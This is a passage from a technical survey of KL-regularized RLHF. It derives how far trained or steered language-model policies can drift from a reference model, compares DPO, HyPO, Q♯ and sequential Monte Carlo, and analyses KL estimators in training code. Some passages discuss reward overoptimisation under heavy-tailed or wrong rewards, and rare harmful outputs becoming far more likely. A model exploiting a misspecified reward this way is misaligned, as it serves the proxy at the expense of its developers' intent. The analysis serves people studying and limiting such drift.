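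In the pass/fail example without rescaling, one round at β = 1 moves the policy by 0.0097 nats. Ten rounds with resetting move it 4.56 nats from the original model and raise the pass rate from 1% to 99.6%. The KL from each round's own reference is below 0.125 nats, so the ten values sum to less than 1.25. A developer who logs only the divergence from the current reference would therefore see nothing unusual. To measure the total drift, the developer has to keep the original model and compute the divergence from it. If the reward stays the same, the log(1/p) ceiling still holds under resetting, with p measured under the original reference.

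### Other penalties give other limits

The exponential in the ratio bound comes from the reverse KL penalty. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, give the optimum for a whole family of divergences. The ratio π*/ρ is always an increasing function of the reward, but its shape depends on the divergence. For forward KL it is

π*(y) / ρ(y) = β / ( λ − r(y) )

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is less than R, no limit on this ratio follows from R and β. Take a pass/fail reward with β = 0.5. However rare passes are under the reference policy, the optimum passes at least half the time, because giving up half of everything else adds only 0.69 nats of forward KL. With reverse KL and a reference that passes 1% of the time, the pass rate at the same β was 6.9%.

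A mixture of reverse KL and chi-squared divergence limits the ratio much more strictly. The formula in Wu and colleagues implies that the largest possible ratio M satisfies log M + 2M ≤ 2 + R/β. At R/β = 10, the ratio can be at most 5.2, compared with 22,026 under reverse KL. This is partly because the mixture adds a second penalty at the same β, but its limit also grows roughly in proportion to R/β instead of exponentially.

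### Rewards without a known range

The limits that contain R require a reward with a known range. In the best-of-n paper, Mroueh calls this assumption unrealistic, because a typical reward model ends in a linear layer that can output any number. A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so their rewards have a finite range R. But R covers every possible string, including nonsense that the developer has never seen and that was not in the reward model's training data, so it can be much larger than the range in a sample of ordinary outputs.

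The identity for the two divergences and the variance integral still hold whenever the averages in them are finite, but the distance they imply depends on how quickly high rewards become rare. Suppose rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. As in the Brownian example, tilting then shifts the mean without changing the spread, and the KL is σ²/(2β²). If rewards are scaled to σ = 1 and β is 0.1, as in the news summary experiments by Ziegler's team, the optimum would be 50 nats from the reference.

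Mroueh shows that if a reward's tails are no heavier than Gaussian, the reward gain is at most σ·√(2·KL). Since the optimum also satisfies KL ≤ gain/β, its KL is at most 2σ²/β², which is four times the value for a Gaussian reward.

With heavier tails, β has a critical value. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean c, the KL is 0.31 nats at β = 2c and 7.6 nats at β = 1.1c, and it goes to infinity as β falls to c. When β is at or below c, z is infinite and the problem has no optimum, because shifting the policy further toward high rewards can always add more reward than penalty.

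If the tails are heavier than exponential, this happens at every β. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy could follow the reference 99.9% of the time and otherwise produce only outputs with rewards above a million. The reference produces such outputs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the KL is at most 0.001 · log(10¹⁸), or about 0.04 nats, yet the average reward rises by about 1,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies this case for rewards that are wrong and, according to its subtitle, KL regularization does not mitigate the problem.

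A developer can restore the limits by clipping rewards to a chosen interval before training. This fixes R, whatever the reward model outputs. Every output that reaches the ceiling then earns the maximum reward, so p becomes the reference policy's chance of reaching the ceiling, which is usually far larger than its chance of producing the single highest-scoring string. But the tilted policy no longer prefers a superb answer to one that only just reaches the ceiling.

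## What still holds when the policy is only approximately optimal

Training never quite reaches the tilted policy, because it stops after a limited number of steps and learns from samples. The network may also be unable to represent the tilted policy, as Korbak and colleagues note. The limits in the previous section come from the tilted policy's formula, so they don't automatically apply to a trained model. The R/β limit on KL still holds as an average over prompts, but the ratio bound does not.

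### Shortfall as distance from the optimum

For a single prompt, any policy π has a regularized objective of β log z − β·KL(π ‖ π*), the identity that showed the tilted policy to be the unique optimum. The best possible value is β log z, so

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Averaging both sides over prompts gives the same identity for the whole objective. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for every policy that produces only outputs the reference can produce. The proof doesn't depend on what the network can represent.

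A policy whose objective is ε below the best has a KL divergence of exactly ε/β nats from the tilted policy. At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.05 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' rates of any behaviour can then differ by at most 50 percentage points. A shortfall of 0.001 lowers that limit to about 7 points.

Developers rarely know ε, because the optimal value depends on z, and estimating z takes roughly exp(KL) samples from the reference policy.

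Theory can sometimes limit the shortfall instead. Hong and colleagues study a learner that estimates the reward from noisy feedback and adds a bonus so that, with high probability, its estimate is never too low. The learner then uses the tilted policy for that estimate. They prove that its shortfall is at most the mean squared overestimate on its own outputs, divided by β. If the estimate is never more than 0.1 too high and β is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.1, which is one nat at that β. Halving β would raise the limit to four nats.

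The learner selects from a fixed set of reward functions, and even the best of these may be wrong by up to ζ on some outputs. The guarantee therefore allows a shortfall proportional to ζ²/β in every round, no matter how much data the learner receives. Setting the learner's bonus also requires knowing ζ in advance.

### A bound that needs no closeness to the optimum

Comparing the exact optimum with the reference policy gave the limit R/β for conversations with random replies. The same comparison works for any policy whose regularized objective is at least the reference's:

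KL(π ‖ ρ) ≤ ( E_π[r] − E_ρ[r] ) / β ≤ R/β

where the KL and both expected rewards are averages over prompts. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, state this limit as 2R′/β for rewards between −R′ and R′. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive it for each prompt separately. Both papers state it for the exact optimum, which is more than the argument needs.

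Training usually starts from a copy of the reference policy, so the limit on KL divergence holds if the regularized objective is no worse at the end of training than at the start. This is true even if the network is far from the optimum or can't represent it. If the objective ends δ worse, the limit rises by δ/β.

The condition applies to the true objective, meaning the actual expected reward and KL divergence, with the reward and prompts used in training. The figures logged in training may differ because some estimates of the penalty are biased. A developer can still check the condition without computing z, by sampling from both models and comparing average reward minus β times the average log ratio.

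The pass/fail example from the previous section shows how the two results are related. The reference model passes 1% of the time, a pass has a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. Each policy in the table changes only the overall pass rate, keeping the relative probabilities among passing outputs and among failing outputs the same as in the reference.

| Pass rate | Regularized objective | Nats from tilted policy | Nats from reference | Reward gain/β |
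|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference) | 0.010 | 5.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.086 | 4.54 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.339 | 2.01 | 1.61 | 4.9 |
| 99.6% (tilted) | 0.540 | 0 | 4.56 | 9.9 |
| 100% | 0.539 | 0.004 | 4.61 | 9.9 |

A partly trained policy is far from the optimum but close to the reference, and the comparison bound applies to it at every stage of training. The bound does not apply to a policy that collapses onto one passing program that the reference generates once in a billion samples. That policy is 20.7 nats from the reference, so its objective is 1 − 2.07 = −1.07, which is below the 0.01 that training started from.

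### Average drift and drift on a single prompt

The exact optimum satisfies the R/β limit on every prompt, but a policy that only beats the reference on average can do very badly on some prompts if it makes up for this on others.

For example, take R = 1 and β = 0.1. On 95% of prompts, the reference passes 10% of the time and the trained policy always passes. The KL on these prompts is 2.3 nats, and the objective rises by 0.67. On the other 5%, every output earns the same reward, but the policy always writes one particular string, which puts it 100 nats from the reference and lowers the objective there by 10. Averaged over all prompts, the objective still rises by 0.14, and the KL is an unremarkable 7.2 nats.

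Markov's inequality limits how common prompts with a large KL can be. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches c is at most its average divided by c. With an average KL of at most 10 nats, no more than 10% of prompts can have a KL of 100 nats or more.

A small shortfall gives a better limit. Let ε(x) be the shortfall on prompt x alone. The best value for that prompt is at least the reference's average reward, so

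KL on prompt x ≤ ( R + ε(x) ) / β

The KL divergence on a prompt can therefore be far above R/β only if the shortfall on that prompt is large, and Markov's inequality limits how many prompts can have a large shortfall. The table compares the two limits for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

| KL on a prompt | Largest share of prompts if the average KL is at most 10 nats | Largest share if the average shortfall is 0.05 |
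|---|---|---|
| 20 nats or more | 50% | 5% |
| 50 nats or more | 20% | 1.3% |
| 100 nats or more | 10% | 0.6% |

### Rare behaviours lose their ceiling

Suppose the reference policy does something harmful once in a billion outputs, and R/β is 10. The ratio bound limits the tilted policy to 22,026 times that rate, about 0.0022%. A policy that is only close to the tilted policy, or only within 10 nats of the reference, can do it far more often:

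| What is known about the policy | Highest possible rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| It is the tilted policy | 0.0022% |
| It is 0.01 nats from the tilted policy | 0.26% |
| It is 0.5 nats from the tilted policy | 7% |
| It is 10 nats from the reference | 52% |

The last row uses only the KL limit. Also requiring the policy to score at least as high as the reference on the objective rules out only a few of these cases. Suppose the harmful behaviour and an ordinary success both receive a reward of 1, and the reference succeeds 7% of the time. A policy could then produce the harmful behaviour 40% of the time and an ordinary success the other 60%. Its KL from the reference is 9.2 nats, so at β = 0.1 its objective is 0.079, compared with 0.07 for the reference.

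Song and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the probability ratio for an output y can be as large as exp(KL/π(y)). At a KL of 1 nat, an output that the trained policy produces 10% of the time can be about 22,000 times more likely than under the reference model. The KL constrains this ratio less for outputs that are rarer under the trained policy.

The lower limit disappears too. The tilted policy can't completely drop a behaviour that the reference has, but a policy very close to the tilted one can. The policy in the last row of the pass/fail table never produces a failing output, and its shortfall is less than 0.001. If the tilted policy refuses 1% of the time, a policy that never refuses can be as little as 0.01 nats away from it.

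*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a bound for policies whose probability ratios to the reference stay within the tilted policy's limits. If such a policy π has a shortfall of ε, the average of π*/π over outputs from the tilted policy π* is at most 1 plus a constant times ε/β. The constant depends on exp(2R/β), which is about 485 million at R/β = 10, so the bound may be useful only when the shortfall is extremely small.

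A different penalty would preserve more of the ceiling. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that KL regularization is too weak and propose a training method that adds a chi-squared penalty. They measure coverage by averaging π/ρ over the policy's outputs, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so even a huge ratio adds little to the KL penalty.

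The comparison argument gives a different bound when the penalty is β(average ratio − 1). This penalty is also zero at the reference, so any policy that does at least as well as the reference has an average ratio of at most 1 + R/β, or 11 in the example. A behaviour with probability p under the reference and q under the policy contributes at least q²/p to that average. So q is at most √(11 · 10⁻⁹), about 0.01%, even if the policy is far from optimal.

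### Close to the optimum but far from the reference

Some training methods come with a guarantee in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outputs. This is weaker than guaranteeing a small shortfall, because a small shortfall implies a small total variation by Pinsker's inequality, but no similar bound holds in the other direction.

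*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the reference never produces some output, so the tilted policy never does either. A policy that produces this output with probability ε > 0, and otherwise follows the tilted policy, is within ε of the optimum in total variation, but its KL from the reference and its shortfall are both infinite.

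A neural language model gives every string some probability, so the KL is finite, but it can still be large. Suppose the reference gives each token in a 200-token string of gibberish a probability of 1/50,257, as if picking from GPT-2's vocabulary at random. A policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise follows the reference has a KL of 21.6 nats.

Misra's team excludes such cases by assuming that |log(π/ρ)| is at most V/β for every policy the method might return and every output. If costs run from 0 to C, a policy within ε of the optimum in total variation then has a shortfall of at most 2ε(C + V). With C = V = 1 and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.04. But covering the gibberish string at β = 0.1 requires a V of about 216, which raises the bound to 4.3, more than four times the range of costs.

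Assumptions of this kind are common. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes that its policy class contains the ideal policy and that, for every policy in the class, each output's log-probability is within a fixed distance of the average. Song and colleagues consider a "global coverage" condition, which caps how many times likelier any policy can make an output than the reference does. One way to guarantee this is to give every string a minimum reference probability. But there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ strings of 200 tokens, so that minimum is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, and the cap it guarantees is at least about 10⁹⁴⁰.

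These papers assume a ratio bound rather than derive it from training. The assumption may be reasonable for outputs that resemble the training data, but a network's architecture doesn't enforce it for other outputs.

### When training never samples from the policy

The comparison bound requires the policy to do at least as well as the reference on the regularized objective. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) doesn't check this condition. It trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, each labeled with the answer people preferred, and uses the tilted policy's formula to treat β log(π/ρ) as a reward. It never samples from the policy during training.

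Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fit its data almost perfectly and still end infinitely far from the reference. In their example there are three possible answers, and the reference produces only two of them. The policy's implied reward is slightly too low for both, so their probabilities sum to less than 1, and the remainder goes to the third answer. If the implied reward is 0.01 too low and β is 0.1, the third answer gets 9.5% of the probability. The training loss doesn't penalize this because the data contain no example of the third answer. *Beyond RLHF* also notes that DPO can produce responses the reference would never select, whereas the KL term in reinforcement learning prevents this.

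Song's team proposes a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a reverse KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the policy. They tested both on summaries of Reddit posts, using two sizes of the open model Pythia:

| Model | Method | KL from reference (nats) | Win rate judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
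| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

Summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger DPO model drifted at least 1.3 nats per token from its reference model. HyPO's KL penalty reduced the drift by 29% to 40%, and the summaries improved. HyPO still has no R/β guarantee, because its objective combines the KL penalty with the DPO loss instead of an explicit reward.

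### Measuring drift directly

A developer can measure drift directly instead of relying on a bound. They sample answers from the trained policy on a fixed set of prompts, compute the log ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and average the results. Song's team did this on 300 validation prompts while training for five passes over the data, and found that HyPO drifted less than DPO. Sampling several answers per prompt also shows whether a few prompts account for most of the drift.

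If log ratios have a standard deviation of 10 nats, the average of 300 independent samples has a standard error of about 0.6 nats. That is precise enough to compare training methods, but it gives little information about rare outputs. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 answers will be missing from 300 samples 74% of the time. Even if none of the 300 answers shows the behaviour, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million samples.

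Outputs missing from the sample can also distort the KL estimate. If the policy writes the 200-token gibberish string once in 1,000 answers, the string adds about 2.2 nats to the true KL. Three out of four tests with 300 samples would miss the string, and their KL estimates would be too low by about that much. The standard error is computed from the same samples, so it would not reveal the problem.

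A developer can compute the probability of any string under both models, and so can measure how much more likely a specific harmful answer has become without waiting for it to appear in a sample. But this only tests the wording the developer chose, and the same harmful answer can be worded in a vast number of other ways.

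## Learned desirability functions and errors that grow with length

The policies in the last section came from training a network's weights. Some methods instead leave the reference model as it is and change only how it picks tokens. At each prefix s, they multiply the reference's next-token probabilities by an estimate ẑ of desirability and rescale:

π̂(w|s) = ρ(w|s) · ẑ(sw) / Ĝ(s), with Ĝ(s) = Σ ρ(w|s) · ẑ(sw)

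The decoder samples from the tilted policy if its learned estimate ẑ equals z, the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations of each prefix. This approach is attractive because a small network can compute ẑ for a much larger model. But the decoder uses ẑ at every token, so small errors can add up as the response gets longer.

### Training a network to estimate z

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the reference model complete many prefixes and trains a network by squared error to predict the final reward. The decoder uses exp(predicted reward/β) as ẑ, so it exponentiates an average reward, while z averages the exponentiated rewards. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this difference leads to the wrong choice. Suppose a model first goes left or right. Left always earns 0.1, while right earns 1 with probability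 5% under the reference and otherwise nothing. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so as β goes to zero, controlled decoding always goes left. The tilted policy goes right, because it can also steer the second step to get the reward of 1.

Controlled decoding can also drift further for its smaller reward. If the reference goes left 1% of the time, always going left is 4.6 nats from the reference, and going right and then collecting the 1 is 3.0 nats. (Zhou's team puts the second figure at log(1/0.99), which leaves out the log 20 nats for picking the rewarded branch.)

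Q♯ learns the whole distribution of final rewards under the reference. For a pass/fail reward, the network only has to predict p(s), the probability that the reference passes when it continues from prefix s. The desirability is then z(s) = 1 − p(s) + p(s)·exp(1/β), so the same network works for any β. For each training text, the steered policy generates tokens up to a random position and the reference completes the rest. The prefixes after the switch become training examples, labelled with the final reward. Training therefore covers prefixes that the steered policy reaches, while the target remains the reward distribution under the fixed reference.

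Zhou's team used a one-billion-parameter network to steer eight-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They set β to 0.1 for Q♯.

| Task and model | Reference accuracy | Controlled decoding (KL in nats) | Q♯ (KL in nats) | Q♯'s gain/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% (6.39) | 78.4% (2.65) | 0.93 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% (7.43) | 85.1% (3.67) | 0.22 |
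| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% (15.27) | 27.1% (7.14) | 0.17 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% (26.8) | 46.7% (8.69) | 0.28 |

Q♯ beats controlled decoding on both accuracy and KL in every row. The last column gives the largest KL that a policy with the same accuracy gain could have and still do at least as well as the reference on the regularized objective. Q♯'s KL is 3 to 42 times that limit, so on these figures it does worse than the unsteered reference on the objective it was designed to maximise. The comparison is rough, because the accuracies come from sampling at a temperature of 0.8 with the least likely tokens excluded. Still, the exact z gave a pass rate of 99.6% at this β in the earlier pass/fail example, so the learned estimate must differ considerably from z.

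The main theorem in *Q♯* bounds the shortfall summed over K rounds of training. For pass/fail rewards, the bound is a constant times

A · ( √( B · Σ E[(1 − p)/p] ) + B · max(1/p) )

A is the number of possible tokens, p is the reference's chance of passing after a given prefix and token, and the sum runs over rounds and positions. B grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the learner can choose from. The average shortfall per round falls at least as fast as 1/√K if the learner's class contains the true reward distribution. But one wrong token can ruin a proof, and p is then close to zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

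Steering did fix one fault that ordinary training couldn't. In a path-finding puzzle with d branches, a model trained on next-token prediction had learned to pick a branch at random, so it was right 1/d of the time. Q♯ and controlled decoding both raised its accuracy to nearly perfect. REINFORCE, which updates the model's own weights, did no better than 1/d, and DPO reduced accuracy to zero.

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a value network. It uses an already aligned model, for example one trained with DPO, and considers ten candidate tokens at each position. The aligned model completes the text after each candidate, a reward model scores the result, and the decoder multiplies the aligned model's probability for that token by exp(score/α). On 300 prompts in each of three setups, GPT-4 rated the final answer at least as good as the DPO model's in 70%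 to 77% of cases. If completions run to the full 2,048 tokens, producing one answer requires generating about 21 million tokens.

### How token errors add up

The bound by Guan and colleagues covers a single step: if the error in log ẑ varies by at most s across the possible next tokens, the steered step is within s²/8 nats of the exact one. If every error lies between −δ and δ, s is at most 2δ and the limit is δ²/2. By the chain rule, over T tokens,

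KL( π̂ ‖ π* ) ≤ Tδ²/2

For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 this is 5 nats, and for 10,000 tokens it is 50.

An error of 0.1 in log z is already hard to achieve. When β is small and the reward is pass/fail, it requires estimating the reference model's chance of passing to within a relative error of about 10%. If that chance is 1%, getting the relative standard error down to 10% takes about 9,900 completions from a single prefix. A network can share data between prefixes, but then it has to generalise correctly.

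Many methods learn the soft value β log z, and dividing its error by β gives the error in log z. An error of 0.01 in reward units becomes δ = 0.1 at β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2 at β = 0.05. For 1,000 tokens, halving β therefore quadruples the KL limit from 5 nats to 20 and doubles the possible shortfall from 0.5 to 1. When Zhou and colleagues lowered β, controlled decoding's KL rose sharply and its accuracy eventually fell below the reference's, while Q♯ was more stable.

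The bound is nearly tight. Suppose the reference writes 1,000 fair coin tosses and every output earns zero, so z is 1 everywhere and the tilted policy is the reference. Let log ẑ be 0.1 after heads and −0.1 after tails. The steered policy then picks heads 55% of the time, which puts it 5.0 nats from the reference without gaining any reward. The share of outputs with at least 550 heads rises from less than one in 1,000 to about half.

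*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of similar failures. A process verifier scores unfinished text, as an estimate of z does. In one example, the reference picks each token at random from a, b and c, and an output is valid if it contains no c. The estimate is exact except when the text so far ends in a, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. Every output is still valid, but with ε = 0.1 the share of a's rises from 50% to 52.4%. Over 10,000 tokens, the expected number of a's is nearly five standard deviations too high, and the steered policy has almost no overlap with the right distribution. The paper proves that the total variation distance grows at least in proportion to ε√T until it reaches a constant.

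In the other example, the estimate lags by one token. The reference writes random zeros and ones, the reward is the share of ones, and β is 1/T, so the tilted policy writes a one 73% of the time. If ẑ for each prefix is the true z of the prefix one token shorter, then ẑ is the same for both possible next tokens. Steering therefore has no effect. Although ẑ is always within a factor of 2 of z, the steered policy is 0.12 nats per token from the tilted one, or 120 nats over 1,000 tokens.

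### What the exact z gains by telescoping

With the exact z, the log ratios of the tokens telescope, and no output can gain more than R/β nats however long it is. That cancellation depends on the linear Bellman equation, which a learned estimate need not satisfy. Define its violation at a prefix as

η(s) = log ẑ(s) − log Ĝ(s)

This is positive when the estimate at s is higher than the average of the estimates one token later. Adding up the log ratios for a whole output y now gives

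log( π̂(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) = log ẑ(y) − log ẑ(x) + Σ η(sₜ)

If ẑ stays within the range that z can take, the first two terms contribute at most R/β. If no violation exceeds η, the sum is at most Tη, so the limit becomes R/β + Tη. With R/β = 10, T = 1,000 and η = 0.01, the limit is 20 nats instead of 10, which squares the largest possible ratio. Errors of up to δ in log z allow violations of up to 2δ. In the coin example, the output with 1,000 heads becomes about 10⁴¹ times as likely but remains extremely rare.

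The target in controlled decoding is ẑ = exp(average reward/β), and by Jensen's inequality the average of ẑ over next tokens is never below its current value. With exact averages, every violation is therefore zero or negative, and no output gains more than R/β. The target is still wrong, but this limit doesn't grow with length.

The same argument tightens a bound for Transfer Q*. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when the aligned model is the exact tilted policy for a reward between 0 and r_max, their decoder's KL from the original reference is at most

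( 1/β + T/α ) · r_max

where β is the aligned model's penalty weight. For r_max = 1, β = 0.1, α = 1 and T = 1,000, this is 1,010 nats. With exact average rewards, tilting the aligned model adds at most r_max/α in total, because the violations are again never positive. The T then disappears and the limit is 11 nats. In practice the algorithm scores each candidate from a single completion, and with that much noise the argument no longer applies exactly.

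An estimate of z with no violations is the exact z for some other reward. Rohatgi and colleagues call such estimates consistent and prove that steering with them doesn't amplify errors as outputs get longer. If the implied reward is wrong by at most βδ on every finished output, the total KL from the tilted policy is at most δ²/2, regardless of the number of tokens.

Cohen and colleagues get consistency from a trained policy π by defining the value of a prefix as a starting value plus the sum of β log(π/ρ) over the tokens so far. Because π's next-token probabilities sum to 1, this value satisfies the Bellman equation at every prefix, whatever the network's weights. Training only has to make the final value match the reward. But the implied reward is now a sum of T terms, one per token, so its error can grow with length.

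### When the network can't represent the target

One could also sample from the tilted policy by some computationally intensive method and train a model to imitate the samples. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this kind of imitation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure the error between two models P and Q by squared Hellinger distance, the sum over outputs of (√P(y) − √Q(y))². For any score between 0 and 1, the two models' average scores differ by at most the square root of this sum.

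If the target is among the models the learner can choose from, ordinary next-token training has an error bound that doesn't depend on length. With a million candidate models and 10,000 samples, the squared distance between the learned model and the target is below 0.0037 with 99% confidence, so the average of any such score is off by at most 0.06.

If the target isn't among the available models, the error can again grow with the length T. The paper gives cases where the best available model has a squared distance of ε², but next-token training finds one whose squared distance is of order Tε² (until it reaches a constant). For ε² = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, that is 0.1, ignoring constants. No objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid a factor proportional to T in the worst case. A different estimator can avoid it, but requires a min-max optimisation that the paper describes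 as impractical. For a simple class of models with fixed features, the paper proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of T.

These are worst cases, and a particular transformer may not behave this way. They show how much depends on the assumption that the model class contains the target, which the guarantee for Q♯ also requires.

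### Resampling partial texts

A decoder can correct for an imperfect estimate by reweighting finished texts. By the exp(KL) rule, this takes about 150 samples when the gap between the steered and tilted policies is 5 nats, and about 5 × 10²¹ when it is 50 nats. Sequential Monte Carlo instead makes the corrections during generation.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write K texts in parallel. After each token, every partial text gets a weight, and the algorithm draws a new set of K from the old one in proportion to the weights. Promising texts get copied and poor ones disappear. The "twist" is a learned ẑ. If the steered policy picks the tokens, the weight at each prefix before the last step is

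Ĝ(s) / ẑ(s) = exp(−η(s))

so resampling corrects exactly the Bellman violation. A final weight brings in the true reward. As K grows, the result approaches the tilted policy however bad the twists are, but bad twists need a larger K, and each extra text costs another run of the model.

Zhao's team trains the twists contrastively. Training raises ẑ on prefixes of texts sampled from the tilted policy and lowers it on prefixes sampled in proportion to ρ·ẑ. When exact samples are too rare, it uses the algorithm's own weighted texts instead. An alternative loss penalizes the squared violation η² directly.

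One test used a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. The target was the tilted policy restricted to stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one such story by ordinary sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. With enough texts, resampling with learned twists sampled almost exactly from the target, even when the unsteered model picked the tokens. Letting the steered policy pick them reduced the number of texts needed by orders of magnitude. Resampling then made no visible difference, so in this case a good ẑ mattered more than the correction.

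The twists were less accurate on a harder task, in which the model wrote 15 tokens to fit a given continuation. The policy steered by contrastive twists was 23.9 nats from the tilted policy, or 1.6 nats per token. With T = 15, the bound Tδ²/2 implies that log ẑ was wrong by at least 1.8 at some prefixes. A model trained directly on samples from the target was 13.3 nats from it.

The method also lets a developer measure shortfall by bounding log z for the prompt. The weights from an ordinary run give, on average, a lower bound on log z. A second run gives an upper bound, but it must include one exact sample from the tilted policy, which is difficult to get. If the two bounds are close, the developer can compute any policy's KL from the tilted policy, and so its shortfall.

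### Backtracking

Resampling can drop a bad partial text, but it never goes back to revise a token. VGB, the algorithm in Rohatgi and colleagues, takes a random walk on the tree of prefixes. At prefix s, it moves forward to sw with weight ρ(w|s)·ẑ(sw) or deletes the last token with weight ẑ(s). Half the time it stays at s instead, which the proof requires. The late estimate in the earlier example doesn't help choose the next token, but it shows whether the last one was a mistake, and VGB can then delete it.

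Multiplying all the weights at s by the reference's probability of writing s shows why this works. The link between any prefix and its parent then has the same weight from both ends, ρ(prefix)·ẑ(prefix). In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished output y has only one link, with weight ρ(y)·ẑ(y). If the algorithm uses the true reward for finished outputs, this weight is ρ(y)·exp(r/β), so the walk visits finished outputs in exactly the tilted proportions, even though the estimates at unfinished prefixes are wrong.

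Errors at those prefixes affect only the running time. If ẑ is within a factor of 1 + ε of z at every prefix, the walk needs on the order of T²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms. It is then at a finished output with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T), so it may need on the order of T restarts. A known refinement reduces the total, including restarts, to about T². For 1,000 tokens, that is on the order of a million steps, compared with 1,000 for ordinary decoding.

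The guarantee is much weaker if ẑ is accurate only on average over the tilted policy's prefixes. The number of steps then grows like T⁵, and the theorem guarantees only that most of the tilted policy's outputs don't become too rare. For T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, outputs that make up at least 90% of the tilted policy's probability become at most about 580,000 times less likely. Training by regression may not achieve even this kind of accuracy. The paper shows that neither a small mean squared error in the soft value nor a small average relative error in ẑ under the reference policy is enough to give any efficient algorithm a useful guarantee.

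VGB came closer to the target than plain steering on the a, b, c task, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB's error in the distribution of test lengths was 70, against 92 for plain steering, while the mix of data types and the number of distinct tests were about the same. VGB also wrote more coherent 32-token sentences without the letter e, using a simple formula for ẑ instead of a trained network. To save time, all these experiments stopped the walk at the first finished output, which can bias the results, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

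## How training code computes the KL penalty, and which objective it optimises

The limits on drift in the earlier sections assume that training maximises reward minus β times the reverse KL divergence. That divergence is a sum over every possible output, which training code can't compute exactly, so the code estimates it from sampled outputs. Some popular estimation methods optimise a different objective or apply no penalty.

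### Two estimates of the same number

Suppose the policy π has just produced an output y. Two common estimates of its KL divergence from the reference are

K1 = log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

K3 = ρ(y)/π(y) − 1 + log( π(y) / ρ(y) )

The names K1 and K3 come from a blog post by John Schulman. K1 is the log ratio whose average defines the reverse KL. K3 adds the term ρ/π − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's outputs, so both estimates are right on average. K1 is negative for any output that is less likely under the policy than under the reference, whereas K3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

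If the reference model refuses 1% of the time and the policy refuses half the time, K1 is 3.91 for a refusal and −0.68 for an answer, while K3 is 2.93 for a refusal and 0.30 for an answer. Both average 1.61 nats over the policy's responses.

Either estimate is fine for a progress chart. Training also needs a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's weights, and an estimate can have the wrong gradient even if its average is correct.

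### The same estimate in the reward or in the loss

Code can either subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward or add the same term to the loss (the quantity the software minimises). When the term is in the reward, the reinforcement learning algorithm treats the result as a fixed score and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. When it is in the loss, automatic differentiation computes how the estimate changes with the weights while the sampled outputs stay fixed.

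The average of an estimate k depends on the weights in both ways, because they determine which outputs the policy produces and also the value of k for each one. By the product rule,

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π(y) ]

Putting k in the loss supplies only the first term, and putting it in the reward supplies only the second.

The first term is zero for K1. The reference is fixed, so ∇K1 = ∇log π, and the average of that over the policy's outputs is Σ π·∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. Putting K1 in the loss therefore does not move the policy towards the reference on average, whatever β is, and only adds noise. The second term is then the whole gradient, so putting K1 in the reward is correct.

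When K3 is used in the loss, only the extra term ρ/π contributes to the gradient. Its gradient is −(ρ/π)·∇log π, which averages over the policy's outputs to −Σ ρ·∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π). GRPO computes its penalty this way. Tang and Munos call the effect incidental, because the whole penalty comes from a term meant to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate unbiased but scales the penalty's strength by the same amount.

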